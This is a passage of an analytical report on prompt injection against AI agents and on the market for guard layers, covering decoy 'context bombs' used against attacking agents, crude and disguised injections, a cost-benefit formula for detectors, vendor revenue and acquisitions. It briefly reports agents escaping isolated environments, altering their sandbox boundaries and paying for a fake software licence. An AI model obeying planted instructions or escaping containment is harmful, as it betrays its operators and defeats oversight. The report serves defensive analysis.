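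The design was better than in July because the control runs also had ordinary decoys. Tracebit ran each technique ten times on each model, alongside control runs with the same prompt and two-hour limit. Without any deception, agents typically took over the company's most complex environment in 15 to 20 minutes. Building a fair test was hard because some agents noticed that the cloud account was fake, and others completed attacks that the scoring software failed to recognise.

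Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, gives the headline results, in which deception cut attack success by up to 91% and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive. The cost per success is

average cost of a run ÷ average number of objectives reached per run,

so it rises when runs take longer and again when fewer of them succeed. If runs became five times as expensive and reached a quarter as many objectives, for example, the cost per success would rise 20-fold.

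The 91% figure is a best case. With all nine techniques in place, OpenAI's Astra took nearly nine times as long and reached fewer than half as many objectives, but it still succeeded in some runs, as did GLM and Opus. Astra reached its first objective sooner when the fake report was the only technique in place. Model costs may also matter little to a criminal who uses stolen keys. The delay is probably a bigger problem for such an attacker, if someone responds to the alarm.

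Tracebit sells these decoys, so independent results would be valuable. Chee (2026) reports in *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* that two other companies, Horizon3 and Ensign InfoSecurity, also found that AI models often fall for decoys. The alarm may stay effective longer than any particular text. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, all 59 runs of the attack program ARTEX touched a decoy, most within five minutes.

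Attackers could respond by telling their agents to expect decoys, or by screening what the agents read with a detector. If either step restored most of the lost success with little effort, context bombs would soon stop being useful. The shift in planted text from forbidden subjects to false reports suggests that defenders, too, are moving towards plausible deception, which is harder to filter. Planted text is also a nuisance for honest users, because a company's own agents may read it and its own detectors may flag it.

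### The case for less change

Crude attacks could remain common for years. Planting a command on a web page takes almost no effort, and the command needs to work only on the weakest agents that visit. Small and older models still follow some of these commands, and many companies will keep using those models because they are cheap. A few of the models Zscaler tested paid for the fake software licence, which might be enough to make the scam worthwhile. Even if attackers move to disguised requests against strong agents, they could keep using crude commands against the rest.

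Stronger models may make serious attacks unprofitable. Criminals should lose interest if the chance of success (p) falls faster than the ratio of an attack's value to its cost (V/C) rises. But some new models have been less robust than their predecessors, and better attacking programs have repeatedly undone the gains. A few valuable targets may also justify a long search even when the average attempt loses money.

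A third possibility is that injection works but other crimes pay better. The *AI Security Report 2026* (Sophos, 2026), which draws on casework and observations from more than 625,000 customers, finds that AI is helping attackers carry out familiar operations faster, and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent". The October reports by Markovic and Pogorelec fit this view. They describe criminals who profited from AI systems by taking over exposed models and using stolen keys, which should not require prompt injection. While companies leave models open to the internet, attackers have little reason to spend weeks writing an email to inject an agent.

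This advantage could shrink as companies secure their passwords and servers and give agents more authority over money. Sophos acknowledges that new types of attack may grow as capabilities increase. A criminal group making a steady income from hijacked agents at well-protected companies would be strong evidence against the whole case for expecting less change.

### How well the projections are supported

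The table ranks the projections by how much evidence there is for their direction. For most of them, nobody has a useful estimate of how fast or how large the change will be.

| Projection | Support for the direction | Speed and size |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks persist | Strong. They dominate the web scans and still work on some weak models | Probably years, but it depends on how long weak agents stay in use |
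| More attempts | Fairly strong. The incentives are clear and one repeated scan found a rise | One growth rate, without counts |
| Disguised requests replace commands among attacks that work | Strong in tests, hardly observed outside them | Unknown, since scans miss these attacks |
| Conventional theft stays cheaper | Moderate. It fits the casework and the few confirmed injection losses | Could change as agents gain authority |
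| Defenders use injection | Moderate. A product exists, but attackers have had little time to adapt | Large effects in one company's tests |
| More persistence | Moderate. Many products allow it, and malicious toolsets are increasing | No known rate of successful attacks |
| Criminals sell injection tools | Weak to moderate. One report of development and a market for related tools | Unknown |
| Stronger models make attacks unprofitable | Mixed. Models improve, but so do attackers | Varies by model and target |
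| Worms spread between agents | Weak. Only demonstrations | Could be very fast if R passes 1, and otherwise negligible |

An increase in attempts is more likely than greater use of disguised requests, because more agents would give attackers more reason to plant the texts they already have, even if they learned nothing new. Disguised requests matter more when choosing a guard layer, however, since a detector can catch a growing number of old commands and still miss the attacks that succeed.

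## Why demand for guard layers is expected to grow, and reasons for doubt

A rise in attempted injections doesn't by itself give companies a reason to pay for guard layers. The usual argument for growing demand has four premises:

- Companies are using more agents and giving them more permissions.
- Developers can't fully train injection out of their models.
- Losses from injection will rise.
- Companies will choose guard layers over other remedies.

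### How well the premises hold up

The spread of agents is the easiest premise to accept, although the public data are weak. Gartner (2025), a research company that advises both buyers and sellers of technology, polled 147 IT leaders during a webinar in May 2025. It found that 4% had deployed more than a dozen agents and 24% had deployed fewer. Half were experimenting, and another 17% planned to deploy agents by the end of 2026. People who answer a webinar poll may be keener on the technology than their peers, and the answers are now 18 months old.

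A more recent figure comes from Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42's parent company. In its *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora told investors that agent traffic through one of the company's network services had grown ninefold in nine months. Arora gave no starting volume, and a few heavy users could account for much of the growth, but it is hard to doubt that agent traffic is increasing. Permissions are growing too. PromptArmor's survey of connectors found that some were gaining new tools or the power to alter data.

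The claim that training can't fully remove injection also has good support. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports a talk in which Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, called the problem unsolved because models can't reliably separate instructions from other text. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which sells AI security, but David C reached much the same conclusion at a government agency with no product to sell. However, demand depends on how often injections work and how much damage they do, not on whether some will always get through.

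The weakest premise is that losses will rise. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 more than half of successful cyberattacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. This is a share of attacks, not a count, so the prediction could come true with very few losses. It also combines access control failures with prompt injection, though the two need different remedies. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that AI applications would account for half of all security incident response work by 2028, but this could include many incidents that don't involve prompt injection.

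The best-documented case of harm so far, at Cline, was mild. Losses will probably grow as agents gain permissions, and some data thefts may have gone unnoticed. But these are inferences from what agents can do, and no one has measured such a trend.

The evidence on which remedy companies will choose is mixed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends controls that don't depend on detection, but it also suggests adding classifiers because it thinks fixed limits alone may not balance security and usefulness well. Its members build models and already run such classifiers, so the advice matches what they do.

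Fogel argued that the usual limits can fail when an agent runs the commands. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission for every command the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of the isolated environment meant to contain it. Fogel recommended monitoring agents as they work and stopping them automatically, which is closer to an action check than to a text detector.

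### When a guard layer pays for itself

A company can compare a guard layer's benefit with its cost for each item it checks, such as an email or a tool result. The guard pays when

q × p × r × L > c + f × h.

The left side is the average loss the guard prevents, where q is the share of items that are malicious, p is the chance that a malicious item would succeed without the guard, r is the share of those otherwise successful attacks that the guard stops, and L is the loss from a successful attack. On the right, c is the cost of checking an item, f is the false-alarm rate, and h is the cost of a false alarm, such as staff time.

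Suppose that 1 item in 100,000 is malicious, 5% of malicious items would succeed, the guard stops 90% of those, and a success costs $10,000. Checking an item costs $0.0005, the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, and each false alarm costs $2. All these values are hypothetical. The benefit is then

0.00001 × 0.05 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $0.0045 per item,

and the cost is

$0.0005 + 0.001 × $2 = $0.0025 per item.

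Per million items, the guard prevents an average of $4,500 in losses and costs $2,500. The table shows the effect of changing some values while keeping the rest the same.

| Change | Benefit per item | Cost per item | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.0045 | $0.0025 | Yes |
| More robust model (p = 0.5%) | $0.00045 | $0.0025 | No |
| More robust model, but a success costs $100,000 | $0.0045 | $0.0025 | Yes |
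| More robust model and free checking | $0.00045 | $0.0020 | No |
| More robust model, free checking and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% | $0.00045 | $0.0002 | Yes |
| Staff ignore half the real alarms (r = 45%) | $0.00225 | $0.0025 | No |
| Résumé screening (q = 1 in 100, p = 0.5%, L = $100) | $0.0045 | $0.0025 | Yes |

With the original values, the guard costs more than it saves once p falls below about 2.8%. But a tenfold rise in the loss cancels out a tenfold fall in p, so more robust models won't necessarily reduce demand if companies respond by giving their agents access to more money or data.

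False alarms make up four fifths of the cost, so even a free guard can cost more than it saves, as in the fourth row. In the résumé example, a recruiter with a robust model and small losses has as good a reason to buy a guard as a company that risks $10,000 per attack, because many more of the recruiter's documents contain injections.

The web study by Khodayari and colleagues gives real values for q (about 8 in a million) and p (about 1.6%), at least for crude injections. If each successful injection cost $10,000, a guard that stopped 90% of them would prevent a loss of about $0.0012 per page, less than half the guard's cost in the example. Most of those injections would cost almost nothing. For an agent that reads ordinary web pages, a guard would therefore be worth its cost only if it were much cheaper or the attacks were better than those the study found.

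The test uses average losses, but a company that couldn't survive a single large theft may sensibly pay more than the average, as people do for insurance. A bigger problem is that hardly any company knows its own q, p or L. A seller can make almost any guard look worthwhile by assuming a large enough L, and a sceptical finance department can make it look wasteful by assuming a small one.

### What customers have paid

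Few sellers publish their revenue from guard layers. Palo Alto Networks comes closest with Prisma AIRS, its product for securing AI. In September 2026, the company reported that the product had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions, within four quarters of going on general sale. It had more than 800 customers. A quarter earlier, it had more than 300, according to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, and the company expected to need up to a couple more quarters to reach $100 million.

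This is good evidence that large companies are paying for AI security. They pay roughly $125,000 each, which is too much for a trial subscription. The figure is also more reliable than most marketing, because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading its investors.

Sales of Prisma AIRS are much weaker evidence of demand for injection filters. The product also manages agents' credentials, records what they do and monitors them on employees' computers, and most of its largest sales included several modules. Some customers buy it as part of a bigger package. One payments company's $53 million deal with Palo Alto Networks included a high seven-figure sum for Prisma AIRS, but the price of one product in such a package depends partly on how the seller divides the total. Prisma AIRS also accounts for only about 1% of the $9.1 billion in recurring revenue from the company's newer security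 products.

Another sign of interest is the use of tools that test agents for weaknesses. OpenAI (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use tools from Promptfoo, a start-up it agreed to buy in March. But Promptfoo also offers a free open-source version, so some of these companies may have spent nothing.

### What buyers of companies have paid

Security companies have spent far more buying makers of guard layers than any of them has reported earning from the products. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists eight purchases over 18 months, though some of the prices are estimates.

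| Buyer | Company bought | Price according to Forrester |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million |
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | about $500 million |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million |
| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million |
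| Tenable | Apex Security | about $105 million |

Protect AI made the ProtectAI classifier, and Aim Security found EchoLeak. The acquisition prices total about $2.6 billion, but some are probably too high. Check Point reported paying about $190 million in net cash for Lakera, and SentinelOne told US regulators that it paid about $180 million in cash and shares for Prompt Security. Check Point's figure may not be comparable with the Lakera price used in the total, because net cash usually excludes the money already in Lakera's accounts. Using the buyers' own figures lowers the total to about $2.4 billion.

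The deals have continued, and the buyers have become more varied. Snyk, which helps programmers find security flaws, bought Invariant Labs in June 2025, as Tech.eu's *Snyk acquires AI security pioneer Invariant Labs* (2025) reports. Invariant Labs had demonstrated tool poisoning two months earlier and had a guard layer for agents called Guardrails. Proofpoint bought Acuvity in February 2026 to add protection for agents while they run, according to Cyber Daily's *Proofpoint strengthens enterprise AI security platform with Acuvity acquisition* (2026).

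These purchases show what security companies expect their customers to want, not how much customers are buying now. When F5 announced its $180 million deal for CalypsoAI, it expected the effect on its revenue and operating results to be immaterial, so it was paying for staff, technology and future sales. Forrester thinks the buyers' main motive was to avoid being the only large security company without an AI security product. If that is right, one company's purchase gave its rivals a reason to buy too, even without new evidence of demand.

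The sellers had their own reasons, and Forrester mentions tight security budgets and how hard it is for a small company to meet each country's rules. A founder who expected guard layers to become a huge independent business might have preferred to wait before selling.

### What analysts predict

In August 2026, Gartner forecast that spending on securing AI would grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027 and $7.7 billion in 2028. Even the 2026 figure is partly a prediction, and the forecast covers much more than guard layers.

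| Segment | 2026, $ millions | 2027, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 2,292 |
| Total | 2,835 | 4,783 |

Guard layers fit best under application security and gateways, the control points that a company's AI traffic passes through. Those two segments make up 27% of the total in both years, and they include products that don't look for injections. "Other" makes up nearly half of the total, and Gartner's public summary doesn't break it down. A detector vendor that values its market at $4.8 billion in 2027 is therefore probably overstating it several times over.

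Forecasts for later years differ widely. *$26B in identity deals closed in 2026*, a post on Software Strategies Blog, an industry analyst's personal blog, compares predictions of spending in 2030, which range from nearly $8 billion, by the research company Dell'Oro, to $16.4 billion, by Gartner. Dell'Oro expects about as much spending in 2030 as Gartner expects in 2028. The firms count different things, so averaging their predictions wouldn't produce a better one.

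Gartner also predicts a much larger figure, $204.5 billion in 2030, for spending on security products with AI built in, but the same blog warns that most of that money would go to ordinary security software rather than to protecting AI systems. Securing AI accounts for about 1% of all security spending in 2026, and Gartner expects that share to reach 4.4% in 2030.

Gartner has predicted that "guardian agents", AI systems that oversee other agents, will take 10–15% of the market for agents by 2030. How much money that represents depends on how big the market becomes. Gartner benefits from interest in a new market because it sells advice to technology companies and runs conferences on these subjects, but it would also lose customers if its forecasts were regularly far off.

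Investors have already bet on growth. Ten start-ups that secure agents had raised a total of $3.6 billion by March 2026, according to Software Strategies Blog, which is more than Gartner expects all customers to spend on securing AI this year. Start-ups usually raise money before they have many customers, but this much investment means that a lot of companies need the forecasts to come true.

### Rules, guidance and insurance

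Companies may also buy guard layers because someone requires them, even if the cost test fails. In January 2026, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked the public for information about securing agents. The request doesn't oblige anyone to buy anything, though VentureBeat treats it as a sign of growing regulatory pressure. NIST's existing security frameworks are more useful to a company today, and the Frontier Model Forum considers them still relevant to the computers and networks that agents run on. These frameworks mostly favour limiting and recording access, which a company can do without a detector.

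The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, to be resilient against outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses. Once those rules apply, providers of such systems will need some defence against prompt injection. But the law doesn't prescribe a particular defence, so narrowing a system's permissions might satisfy it as well as adding a filter would.

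OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for language model applications, which probably helps security staff argue for a budget. But OWASP's lists are voluntary, and they don't determine how that budget is spent. Fogel's talk, for example, put more weight on containing a hijacked agent than on recognising the attack.

Insurers could create demand quickly by making a guard layer a condition of cover, as many did with multi-factor login for ordinary cyber insurance. But to set a sensible price, they would need to know how much guard layers reduce claims, and with so few confirmed losses, they have little data to estimate this.

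Large customers may have more influence in the short run. VentureBeat reports that purchasing teams have started asking AI companies for measured attack success rates. These requests could help sellers of guard layers, but a developer could also satisfy these customers with a more robust model.

### If models keep improving

Under the cost test, better models could shrink demand for guards because they reduce p. They may also reduce r if the attacks that still work are the ones a detector tends to miss. In Anthropic's hardest coding test, probes stopped only about a fifth of the attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5. If r were 20% in the first example, the benefit would fall to $0.001 per item and the guard would cost more than it saves, even with p still at 5%.

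Models' robustness to prompt injection will probably improve slowly, since it has sometimes fallen from one model to the next and stronger attackers have undone part of the improvement. A company that changes models several times a year might keep a guard layer solely because its next model could be less robust.

Many companies also don't use the most robust models. Palo Alto Networks says its customers are moving towards models with open weights, which they can adapt with their own data and run on their own computers. The company earns more if this shift creates new systems to protect. But if the shift is real, many agents will run on models that are easier to fool, without a guard layer operated by the model's developer. These customers would have the strongest reason to buy a guard layer separately.

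### Spending on permissions instead

A company can also reduce L by giving its agents less power. If it halves the largest payment an agent can make, it may halve the loss from a hijacked payment, and the limit works even against attacks that no detector recognises. Limiting agents in this way also makes a guard layer less valuable, because the attacks it stops would have done less damage.

The largest recent deals were for companies that manage identities and permissions. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of CyberArk in February 2026, in a deal valued at $25 billion, and the data security company Cyera later bought Oasis Security for $1 billion. Both buyers mentioned AI agents as a reason. As Software Strategies Blog points out, CyberArk manages access for every kind of user, so its price reflects more than expected demand from agents. Even so, the two deals' combined value of $26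 billion is ten times the combined price of the eight companies on Forrester's list.

Arora, the head of Palo Alto Networks, described a case in which an agent escaped its isolated environment, and he blamed a failure to restrict its access properly. This is an argument for permissions. His company now sells both permission controls and detectors, so it benefits from demand for either.

Full defence by design, such as CaMeL, would replace more of what guard layers do, but it still blocks more tasks than most buyers would accept. Narrow permissions do the same to a lesser degree, because an agent's needs change during a long task. Granting each permission only when a step requires it would help, but the Frontier Model Forum lists this as an unsolved research problem. Until someone solves it, companies will tend to give agents more access than the current step requires. An action check can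 partly make up for this by judging whether the agent should use a permission it already has.

For this reason, tighter permissions will probably reduce demand for text detectors more than for action checks. Fogel's advice about monitoring and automatic stopping is consistent with this. A seller whose product only scores text could lose business even if total spending on guard layers keeps rising.

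### Fatigue from false alarms

Security staff who get hundreds of false alarms stop reading alarms carefully. In the table above, the guard loses money if staff ignore half of the real alarms, even though the detector hasn't changed. Companies may respond by turning the detector off or by raising its threshold, which makes it miss more attacks.

The best reply to this objection is that alarms can be handled more cheaply. If a second model reviews each alarm for two cents, instead of a person for $2, the total cost in the example falls from $0.0025 to about $0.0005 per item. The guard is then worth its cost if p is above roughly 0.6%, compared with 2.8% before. This assumes the second model reviews alarms as well as the person does, but it may share the agent's weaknesses. Still, false alarms seem more likely to determine which guard layers companies buy than whether they buy any.

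### A function or a separate product

Companies could use guard layers on every agent and still spend little on them, because the guard layer may come with the model, as it does in many of Anthropic's own agents, or with security software a company already has. Forrester tells security chiefs to expect their existing products to include prompt filtering and agent isolation, and to ask whether these features cost extra.

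OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for running business agents, so that customers can test for prompt injection there. Promptfoo's software finds weaknesses and isn't a guard layer, but agent platforms could build in guard layers too. Their customers may then never choose a guard-layer supplier or see a separate price for the protection.

Some companies will prefer to own their guard layers. In September 2026, Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, bought Guardrails AI, an early developer of open-source guard software. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey, the founders and their team are joining Harvey's product and engineering staff. Harvey evidently valued the function enough to buy a company for it. But Harvey will pay for its future work on guard layers through its payroll, so that spending won't count toward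 sales of security products.

A guard that comes free with a model also reduces the value of buying another. If the built-in guard stops 90% of the attacks that would have succeeded, a second guard can prevent only losses from the remaining 10%. In the first example, even if the second guard stops 90% of those, its benefit is $0.00045 per item, the same as if the model had become ten times as robust. The second guard would be worth even less if it missed the same attacks as the first.

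Start-ups also have little time before larger companies copy them. Runlayer raised its first $11 million in November 2025 to secure connections made through MCP. By March, Cisco had announced controls over MCP connections in one of its existing products. Runlayer still raised another $30 million in June, so at least some investors think there is room for a specialist. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in gateways and governance platforms, and larger security companies to buy the many start-ups entering application security.

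A separate product does have two advantages. A company that uses models from three developers may want the same rules and records for all of them. An outside supplier can also enforce rules specific to that company. Neither advantage is much use to a small business with one assistant and no security staff.

Email security may be the closest precedent for guard layers. Most people use only the spam filter their email provider includes. But Proofpoint, the company that bought Acuvity, built a large business selling extra email protection to organisations, because one convincing message to the right employee can cost them a great deal. If guard layers develop the same way, most agents will have one, but mainly large organisations and those with valuable assets to protect will pay for it separately.
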